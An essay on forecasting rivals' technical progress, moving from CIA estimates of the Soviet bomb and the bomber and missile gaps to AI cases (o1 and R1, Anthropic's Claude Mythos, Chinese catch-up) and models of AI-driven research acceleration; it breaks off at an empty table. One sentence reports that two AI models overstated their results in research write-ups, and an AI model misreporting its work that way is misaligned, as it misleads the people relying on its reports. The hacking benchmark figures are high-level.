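*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the forecasts made by the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates. In October 1946, with very little evidence, the office expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 its analysts thought a bomb before 1953 doubtful and one before 1951 almost impossible. In July 1948 the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, sent President Truman an *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, which gave mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The analysts repeated that judgment on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested a bomb.

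Some prominent people were even more mistaken. According to War on the Rocks, Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, predicted that the Soviets would need 20 years to build a bomb, and Truman thought they would never build one.

The analysts had almost no direct information about the Soviet programme, so they reasoned from its likely supply of uranium. The United States had a near-monopoly of high-grade ore, and prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little ore of any kind. Export controls were also supposed to keep equipment out. The analysts used the American project as a template for the pace of the work.

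Better evidence came from an informant at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. The informant reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month to the Soviet Union, when the entire United States made three to five tons of calcium a year. Calcium that pure, in such amounts, had no use outside a nuclear programme, and 30 tons was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal. Shipping papers and wartime aerial photographs supported the report. In June 1947 the analysts accepted that the calcium pointed to two plutonium-producing reactors, but they objected that known Soviet ore reserves could not supply them. They concluded that the programme was going badly and that January 1950 was the earliest possible date for a bomb.

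The analysts used their belief about ore to dismiss evidence that should have weakened it. Suppose they had thought there was only a 10 percent chance that a large Soviet uranium programme existed, and had judged the calcium shipments 20 times more likely if it did than if it did not. They should then have raised their estimate to 69 percent. In fact, Soviet miners had been working usable deposits in the Urals since at least 1946.

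Steury points to neglect as the cause of the late forecast for the Soviet bomb. No budget or policy obviously depended on a late date. The office wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them on Soviet atomic energy. Its nuclear analysts were mostly scientists, who may have trusted geological data more than informants. They also believed, until at least 1950, that spying on the American project had not helped the Soviets. According to the historian Burr (2009), the spying saved the Soviets a year or two.

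Physical evidence corrected the error. On 3 September 1949, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust on its filters. This was the detection system's 112th alert, and the first 111 all had natural causes. On that record alone, the chance of a bomb was about 1 percent. But the Americans collected more evidence, much of it independent. They flew more sampling missions, two laboratories analysed the dust separately, the navy examined rainwater, and the British sent up their own planes. They were extremely unlikely to all find fresh fission products unless there had been a nuclear explosion. The CIA's estimators were so detached from this work that they repeated their mid-1953 estimate for the first Soviet bomb on 20 September, three days before Truman announced the test.

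Hillenkoetter told Congress that the CIA had been wrong by only "a few months". Even the earliest date in the estimate, mid-1950, was about ten months late, and the most probable date was nearly four years late. A forecaster who gives two dates can defend whichever turns out closer, so critics should judge the forecast by the date it called most likely.

American analysts then made the opposite mistake and overestimated the Soviets. In October 1949, Air Force intelligence judged that the Soviets could already bomb the north-western United States and fly home. Burr notes that the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not begin producing them in quantity until 1953.

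### The bomber gap

The next alarm was about a new jet bomber, which NATO called the Bison, that the Soviet Union displayed publicly in Moscow in 1954. At an air show in July 1955, Western observers counted 28 of them. According to a widely told account, ten flew past, circled out of sight and came back with eight others. By 1956, American analysts were using estimates of Soviet factory capacity to forecast as many as 800 heavy bombers by mid-1960, but the Soviet Union turned out to have fewer than 200.

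The air show was poor evidence for a large fleet. A country building hundreds of bombers would fly its first ones over the capital, and so would a country that had only a few and wanted to look strong. The display was about equally likely in both cases, so it should hardly have changed anyone's estimate of the fleet's size.

The US Air Force, which produced the highest forecasts, was asking for more B-52 bombers. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary, held hearings on air power in 1956, and Congress added more than $900 million to the Air Force's budget. The Soviet government also gained from the exaggeration, since belief in a large Soviet fleet could deter an attack at little cost.

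In July 1956 the CIA's new U-2 spy planes photographed nine bomber bases in the western Soviet Union, and the pictures showed no Bisons. CIA economists also lowered their estimate of the Bison factory's output. The forecasts fell over the next two years, but the flights were secret, so officials could not use the photographs to answer critics in public. The Soviets had good reason to build few Bisons because the aircraft lacked the range to bomb most American targets and return. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev preferred to spend the money on missiles.

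### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and used the same type of rocket to launch the satellite Sputnik in October. So the technical breakthrough was real, and the argument was about how many missiles would follow. In 1958 American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles in 1961, or 1962 at the latest.

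By 1960, the Air Force expected about 200 Soviet launchers in mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50. The Air Force operated America's intercontinental missiles and wanted more of them, and the Army and Navy competed with it for money. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president that year on the claim that the United States was falling behind, and Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

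Some of the evidence already pointed to a small Soviet missile force. American radar could follow Soviet test flights, and there were fewer than a crash programme would probably have needed. Failing to find something is stronger evidence of its absence when the search has been thorough. The U-2s had found almost no launch sites, but they had photographed only a small part of the country, so people who believed in the missile gap could reply that the missiles were somewhere else.

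In August 1960 the Americans recovered the first film from a Corona spy satellite. That mission covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. By September 1961, after more satellite photographs, the intelligence agencies had reduced their estimate to 10 to 25 launchers. The real number was four to six, depending on whether one counts test pads. The first Soviet missile was huge, took hours to prepare and needed expensive launch sites, so the Soviets built few and waited for a better design.

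In both the bomber gap and the missile gap, analysts calculated what Soviet industry could produce if the weapon had top priority, and generals, senators and journalists repeated the result as a forecast of what it would produce. Analysts erred in the other direction on the Soviet atomic bomb. Stalin had made the bomb a top priority, and they underestimated Soviet capacity.

In each case, analysts misjudged the Soviets by relying on American experience. They thought the Soviet bomb was far off, but the Soviets already knew that a bomb would work, which the Americans had had to discover. The Soviets also had spies, captured German scientists and an official American history of the project that anyone could buy. With bombers and missiles, analysts expected the Soviets to want the large forces that American commanders wanted. An analyst who assumes that Chinese AI laboratories will follow the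 American path at the American pace could likewise underestimate or overestimate their progress.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

Steury writes that the Soviets had an "incalculable advantage" in being certain that a bomb could work. OpenAI gave its competitors a similar advantage in 2024, when it announced a new way of training models to reason.

The method first became known through a rumour in November 2023, when news reports citing unnamed insiders said that OpenAI researchers had made a discovery called Q*, which some of them thought might be a step towards artificial general intelligence. The only result reported was that a model could solve school-level mathematics problems. Later reports linked Q* to a project called Strawberry, which led to the model o1. The rumour was therefore right that OpenAI had found something important about reasoning, but this didn't mean that OpenAI would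 have a long lead.

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. The company had trained it to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens those that earn a reward. OpenAI kept the details secret and hid the raw reasoning from users, but it published charts showing that accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning. Competitors now knew which direction to search in and that the search would succeed.

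The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model on 20 November 2024, 69 days after o1-preview. It released the finished model, R1, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. On a 2024 American mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 percent and the then-current version of o1 scored 79.2 percent. DeepSeek also published R1's weights and its training method, which was simple at its core. The model was given problems whose answers a program can check and was rewarded for correct answers. Within weeks, university researchers had reproduced the effect in small models for very little money.

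It is unclear how much OpenAI's announcement sped up DeepSeek's work. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, DeepSeek had already published the reinforcement-learning algorithm it later used for R1. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, which is compatible with Chen's statement. The effect of DeepSeek's own publication is much clearer, because the university researchers worked directly from its paper.

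R1 then gave rise to a misleading rumour that DeepSeek had matched OpenAI for less than $6 million. The figure came from DeepSeek's paper on V3, the model from which it built R1. It covered only V3's final training run and left out earlier experiments, salaries and the cost of buying the chips. Anyone who checked the claim against the paper would have found this.

### Claude Mythos

Nolan's *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Fortune, 26 March 2026) reported that Anthropic had accidentally left a draft blog post about an unreleased model in a public data store. In the draft, Anthropic called the model, Claude Mythos, by far its most powerful and "far ahead" of any other in hacking. Anthropic's staff were in a position to know, since they had trained and tested the model, but they were also preparing to launch it and so had a reason to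 make it sound impressive. Two outside security researchers had separately found the files, and Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a new model. That left little doubt that the model existed, but the only evidence for its abilities was Anthropic's word.

Much of the coverage that followed added no evidence. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model Claude Mythos with dramatically higher scores*, for example, began as a short summary of Fortune's story. A post on X claimed that the model had cost $10 billion to train, and other articles repeated the figure. It probably came from a misunderstanding of remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about spending on data centres.

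Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to Mythos Preview on 7 April and published figures that others could examine. In one experiment, its models tried to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) checked Anthropic's claim against about fifteen hacking benchmarks. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model exploits a known flaw. The evidence that Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws was weaker. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations in May was 262 percent above the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in free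 use of its models to search for flaws. A search on that scale would have found many flaws even with an older model. In the heavily checked code of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Some sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview. As Epoch AI explains, some of those comparisons used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview than the one Anthropic released in April. Others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

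It was also unclear whether Anthropic had made a one-time jump or begun to progress faster. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines Anthropic's own figures for general ability. Progress became 1.86 times as fast if the trend line bends at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it bends one model later, at Opus 4.6. The second estimate is so much higher because it depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, and a single new model cannot establish a new rate. Claude Mythos 5, released two months after Mythos Preview, was only modestly better at hacking, so the early evidence in that field fits a jump better than a lasting change of pace.

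Officials and developers soon began estimating when China would catch up. Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026) reports that on 13 April Anthropic's Jack Clark called Mythos "not a special model" and expected Chinese open-source models to match its abilities within a year and a half. The next day, according to Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the American lead at three to six months, but said that such a large step would make catching up very hard. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that in June Jie Tang of the Chinese developer Z.ai promised a Chinese model equal to Mythos before the end of the year. In July, the analyst scaling01 estimated from trends that China would catch up in general ability around March 2027.

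These sources also had interests at stake. Anthropic was arguing for policies to preserve the American lead, and Bessent was defending his government's record. Z.ai had listed its shares in January and was planning a second listing.

Reports that China had already caught up appeared within three months of the launch. On 28 June, *Chinese AI lab says it can match Anthropic’s all-poweful Claude Mythos* (Mirchandani, 2026) repeated a Wall Street Journal report that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 could match Mythos in cybersecurity tasks. According to SecureWorld's *Alert*, the comparison drew on a test by the security company Semgrep. GLM-5.2 scored about 39 percent on one type of flaw, against 32 to 37 percent for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The test did not compare GLM-5.2 with Mythos, and the claim of broader parity came from Z.ai itself.

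Government tests in July contradicted the reports. UK AISI found GLM-5.2 about level with Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks and with the older Opus 4.5 on longer ones. Both Claude models came out before Mythos Preview. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 was also well behind the best American models in joint tests by UK AISI and CAISI.

A more serious challenger, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, appeared in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it scored 84.5 percent on the hacking benchmark CyberGym, ahead of the best American models Z.ai included. This was weak evidence, because Epoch AI had judged in June that CyberGym was essentially saturated. Anthropic's own tests were more persuasive. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on Chrome's code engine in 50 of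 410 attempts, against 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. A difference that small could easily be chance. Anthropic had some interest in a frightening result because it wanted governments to test powerful open-weight models, but CAISI separately reached broadly the same conclusion.

On that test, a Chinese model nearly matched Mythos Preview a little over four months after its launch, and less than six months after Anthropic's staff began using it. This was well within Clark's year and a half and consistent with a lead of three to six months. Bessent's warning that catching up would be very difficult looks too strong. In early summer, before GLM-5.3 came out, American officials told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that China was catching up faster than intelligence agencies had anticipated.

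Whether China has matched Mythos Preview across hacking as a whole depends on the test. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the American frontier, which would place it near the level of April's models. Barry put it six to seven months behind. Counting back from August, that is the level of American models in January or February, before Mythos Preview.

China may already have passed Mythos Preview in general ability. November's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher on the Progress Index than June's Claude Fable 5. If Fable 5 is at least as capable as Mythos Preview, a Chinese model reached that level about seven months after Mythos Preview's April launch, several months earlier than scaling01's forecast of March 2027. Broader tests could still show that Kimi K3.1 Pro falls short.

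## Projecting how far the leader could advance in a year

If a rumoured breakthrough is real, the forecaster next estimates how much progress it would bring the leader over the coming year. The forecaster adds up the leader's pace month by month, so a month at four times the old pace counts as four months of progress. If *s* is the pace as a multiple of the old one, the year's progress, measured in years at the old pace, is the integral of *s* over the year, which equals its average. The hard part is predicting how *s* will change. Evidence from late 2026 is compatible with about one and a half to six years of progress at the old pace in 2027.

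### A worked example

Suppose the follower starts seven months behind, and the leader's rate of progress climbs steadily over twelve months from the old rate to ten times that. The leader averages 5.5 times the old rate, so in one year it makes as much progress as it would have made in 5.5 years at the old rate. The initial gap, measured the same way, is 0.58 years.

If the follower stays at the old pace, it advances one old-pace year, and the gap grows to 0.58 + 5.5 − 1, or about 5.1 old-pace years. The calendar lag grows much less, to about 9.4 months, because the follower ends the year 0.42 old-pace years above the leader's starting level, a point the leader passed after about two and a half months.

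The follower might instead make the same progress as the leader, seven months later. It would spend the first seven months reaching the leader's starting level and the other five repeating the leader's first five, which produced about 1.2 years of progress at the old pace. The lag would still be seven months, but the gap in ability would be 5.5 − 1.2, or about 4.3 years of progress at the old pace. The follower would end the year that far behind because most of the leader's progress comes late in the year.

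The table compares this example with four other paths. Gains and gaps are in old-pace years.

| Leader's pace | Leader's gain | Gap if the follower stays at the old pace | Calendar lag in that case | Gap if the follower takes the same path seven months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbs steadily from 1 to 3 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 8.2 months | 1.4 |
| Doubles at once and stays at 2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 9.5 months | 1.2 |
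| Grows 21 percent a month, from 1 to 10 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 8.5 months | 3.2 |
| Climbs steadily from 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 9.4 months | 4.3 |
| Jumps at once to 10 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 11.5 months | 5.8 |

Three of these paths end at ten times the old pace, but the leader gains between 3.9 and 10 years of progress at the old pace, depending on the path. A prediction that research will be ten times faster within a year is therefore of little use without dates for the speedup. Even on the steady climb, 70 percent of the progress comes in the second half of the year. If that climb starts three months late and is equally steep, the gain falls from 5.5 years to 3.5.

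These figures cover all progress, including progress from more compute. If algorithms accounted for half of the old pace and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms would have to improve 19 times as fast for the overall pace to reach ten times the old one.

### Returns to research effort

Whether an acceleration continues depends first on how much progress extra research effort buys. Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of rapid AI progress, uses a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

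growth rate of *A* = *k* × *R*^λ ÷ *A*^β

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, or how much a laboratory gets from a given amount of compute, *R* is research effort, and *k* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The ratio λ/β, which Forethought calls *r*, is the number of times efficiency doubles in the long run when research effort doubles.

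The threshold for an intelligence explosion is *r* = 1. While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as laboratories can add staff and equipment. Once AI systems do all of it, doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate varies with *A*^(λ − β). With no new chips, progress then speeds up if *r* is above one and slows down if it is below one.

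Close to the threshold, these changes are gradual. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, *r* is 1.2, and growth speeds up by only 7 percent each time efficiency doubles. The growth rate doubles only after ten doublings of efficiency, about a thousandfold improvement. If λ is 0.4 instead, *r* is 0.8 and growth halves over the same ten doublings. At the old pace of algorithmic progress, a threefold improvement a year, ten doublings would take more than six years. The size of the first boost therefore usually matters more in a one-year forecast than the exact value of *r*.

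Estimates of *r* are rough. When growth is steady, *r* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that both efficiency and effort have been tripling every year, which puts *r* at one. But the estimates of algorithmic progress it reviews go as high as tenfold a year, which would give an *r* of about 2.1.

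People still do much of the research, so Cunningham and colleagues also work out a threshold for partial automation. They measure AI ability on Epoch AI's index, the ECI, where tripling efficiency adds about seven points. When *r* is one, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15 percent more productive to meet the threshold.

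The actual figure was probably lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was close to zero. In an Anthropic survey in spring 2026, staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent a point, compounded, and Cunningham and his co-authors think the staff were exaggerating.

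That comparison suggests that AI progress was not yet self-sustaining, but the conclusion depends on *r*. If *r* is 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7 percent a point, and 9 percent would exceed it. The gain per point also seems to be rising as models become capable of more of the work. In a shorter note with the same title, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

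### Compute, training time and ceilings

Adding researchers, human or artificial, speeds up research less than proportionally. The AI Futures Project estimates that 1,000 times as much top-level research talent would make research only about 25 times as fast. If the same relationship holds at every scale, doubling the talent raises the speed by 38 percent, and a tenfold speed-up takes about 140 times the talent. Aschenbrenner's tenfold speed-up from a million-fold increase in effort implies even lower returns.

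The main obstacle is compute for experiments. In 2024, about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Automated researchers can keep speeding up a laboratory's progress if better thinking can make up for a shortage of chips, but most of them will be waiting for chips if every new idea needs its own large experiment.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labour can replace compute in AI research. They looked at how the laboratories' mix of staff and compute changed as wages and chip prices changed. In one version of their model, labour and compute replace each other easily. In the other, which accounts for experiments near the frontier growing along with the largest models, the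 two are complements, and a shortage of chips would stop an intelligence explosion. With four laboratories and ten years of data, the study cannot show which version is right.

Automated researchers also use compute themselves. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. So far this does not seem to have left too little compute for experiments. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, though the company was also adding compute. OpenAI expects compute to become a tighter constraint as other bottlenecks ease.

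Training time limits how often the feedback loop can repeat. A laboratory gets better AI researchers from a better algorithm only after training a model with it. Suppose each new model makes research 30 percent faster. If training and testing take three months, a year allows four rounds, and research is 2.9 times as fast by the end. If a round takes one month, research is 23 times as fast by the end of the year. Anthropic finished training three successive unreleased models between July and October 2026, so its rounds are probably closer to one or two months than to six. Forethought argues that better algorithms can shorten training runs too. But a laboratory that uses its efficiency gains to train faster cannot also use them to train a bigger model, so each round may bring a smaller improvement.

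Some improvements also have a natural ceiling. If software already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. And if training consists of two processes that cost the same, making one of them free only doubles overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves whatever is easy to test and progress then slows until AI can help with the rest. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest but can reach only the lower branches.

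The size of the available computers may also limit progress. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that recent algorithmic advances help large training runs more than small ones. They estimate that progress in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, is 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. If the best new ideas help only on bigger computers, automated research would stop producing gains until builders installed more chips. But researchers may have found such ideas because they knew their computers would keep growing and looked for ideas that suited larger ones. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for different ideas.

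### AI's effect on research at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI. Its researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, and published their report on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of the company's best models on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that progress had roughly doubled in speed, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) notes that it considered a speedup of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times possible.

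METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. If the pace rose to 1.9 times its old level, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI Anthropic would have been advancing at about 1.2 times the old pace. AI is therefore making the company's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

Employees gave a much higher figure in informal polls, saying the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same amount. Someone who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

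METR's result also makes it hard to argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-time jump rather than the start of a faster pace, because the scores of the three unreleased models show that the trend stayed steep after it. The released models alone could fit a single jump, as Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The multiple of 1.9 may be too high. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, on which AI improves fastest, and METR thinks that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The multiple also depends on the starting date. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that progress on several measures had already sped up when reasoning models appeared, although one coding test showed no such change. A forecaster who used the years before reasoning models as the baseline would therefore get a larger multiple than METR did.

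Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. Anthropic had no obvious interest in a high estimate. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company has promised stronger security by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one year, and that in August it said it had not reached that point.

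El Colombiano's *Anthropic revela cómo mide el riesgo de que su IA se desarrolle* describes measures that Anthropic has also published of its own pace of development. The company estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. If people had spent no time on that 26 percent and worked at their usual speed on the rest, research would have run 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be smaller, because people supervised the work, or larger, because AI also helped with the other 74 percent. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may misjudge who was leading. The rapid rise since February is more informative than the exact level.

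### AI's effect on research at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without help. It sorts the tasks by how long they would take a person. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours.

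If agents did 46 percent of all research work without using any staff time, research would go about 1.85 times as fast. At the 35 percent success rate for longer tasks, it would go about 1.5 times as fast. Both figures overstate the time saved, because staff have to check the results and much research takes longer than eight hours. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in those choices may explain part of the improvement. But agents can also run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for, and a calculation of time saved leaves these out.

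The results vary widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of assignments to monitor a training run, but at only 25 percent of assignments to write code for the systems that serve models to users. A project that needs both will progress only as fast as agents can write the serving code, unless people step in.

OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answers were 40 percent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its compute. If 60 percent of a team with agents would do as well as the whole team without them, the agents add as much as a 67 percent increase in staff. By the AI Futures Project's estimate of returns to talent, that would speed up research by about 27 percent. The question was hypothetical, and few people can say precisely what their team would achieve with 40 percent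 fewer colleagues.

Improvements in OpenAI's models also point to a modest acceleration. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, the frontier has advanced 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only 17 percent faster than Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year since late 2024. Meanwhile, agents' working time per researcher rose elevenfold in 2026. The two figures cover different periods, and much of the extra work may not yet have reached a finished model. Even so, a large increase in agents' work does not bring a proportionate increase in progress.

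### Carrying out ideas and inventing them

Agents seem to be much better at carrying out research ideas than at having them. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

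An earlier METR test had a similar result. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1 percent cost roughly $2,500 of labour. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that six models then tried to improve on an already fast version, each with a budget of up to $10,000 a run. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. METR estimated that people would have gained about 4 percent with the full budget.

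If agents can only carry out ideas, research will speed up until people cannot supply good ideas fast enough. Both tests suggest that, for the models tested, AI's invention of new methods would by itself speed up research by almost nothing. But each test covers a single problem, and models are improving quickly. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas with the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights.

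### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, provides another kind of evidence. A model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts the next fragment of text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) reports the loss of the company's models on a private collection of its own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has now fallen below 0.8. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) uses these figures to calculate that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to compute and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

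OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and only to a smaller extent to automation, so the ratio does not mean that AI has made research seven times faster. The ratio is high partly because progress had been so slow before. Zvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because OpenAI was improving its models mainly through reasoning and other later stages of training. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

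Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objected more broadly on 4 December that loss misses much of what makes models capable, because reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures Kaplan used. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. At Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, that 22-point difference is more than a year and a half of progress. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either, at 0.876, but scores 12 points less than o3.

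Kaplan was arguing against using loss to set limits on AI development, and also said that developers could easily game such a measure. The examples apply equally to forecasting. If loss can stay flat while ability rises quickly, a sevenfold change in one does not imply a sevenfold change in the other. The fall in loss is still good evidence that OpenAI has found a second source of improvement alongside reinforcement learning. It raises the likely pace for 2027, but is little help in estimating how much of that pace comes from AI doing research.

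Automation could matter more for pretraining later. OpenAI thinks AI could conceivably bring a rapid succession of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it recently has in mathematics. But testing an idea for training a large model often requires an expensive experiment, while checking a proof takes little compute.

### When AI might take over the research

Forecast dates for full automation moved much earlier during 2026. In February, a simple model listed in METR's *Notes* predicted that AI would be able to do 99 percent of AI research and development around 2032. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for AI so good at coding that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In May, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system would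 be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, reports that all of its contributors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the contributor with the earliest forecast gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

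The update implies that most of 2027's acceleration would come late in the year. Suppose the leader advances at twice the old pace until July, when AI replaces its best researchers, and then speeds up steadily to ten times the old pace by December. It would make four years of progress, measured at the old pace. If AI didn't replace the researchers until December, the leader would make only about two years of progress in 2027, and most of the effect would come in 2028.

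The update relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, so it doesn't independently confirm METR's finding. Forecasters have also changed their minds quickly. In August 2025, experts gave a 20 percent chance that a combined measure of compute and algorithms would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and experienced forecasters gave 8 percent. A little over a year later, METR's upper estimate for Anthropic reached a threefold pace, though on a different measure. Forecasters who underestimated the acceleration may do so again, or they may now be overreacting to a single report.

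Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such forecasts rely too much on tidy benchmark tasks. Naam cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real research tasks that agents complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the AI 2027 scenario or extrapolations of METR's benchmark had implied. This is a good reason to doubt that agents will soon handle months of research alone. It is a weaker objection to METR's estimate for Anthropic, which measures how quickly the models improved, regardless of who did the work. But that estimate also relies on benchmarks, so real-world ability may have accelerated less than the scores.

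### A range for 2027

The worked example started from the old pace, but the American frontier already seems to be moving faster. In the table, the old pace is Anthropic's rate before October 2025, and 2027 starts at twice that rate.

| Leader's pace in 2027 | Old-pace years gained |
|---|---|
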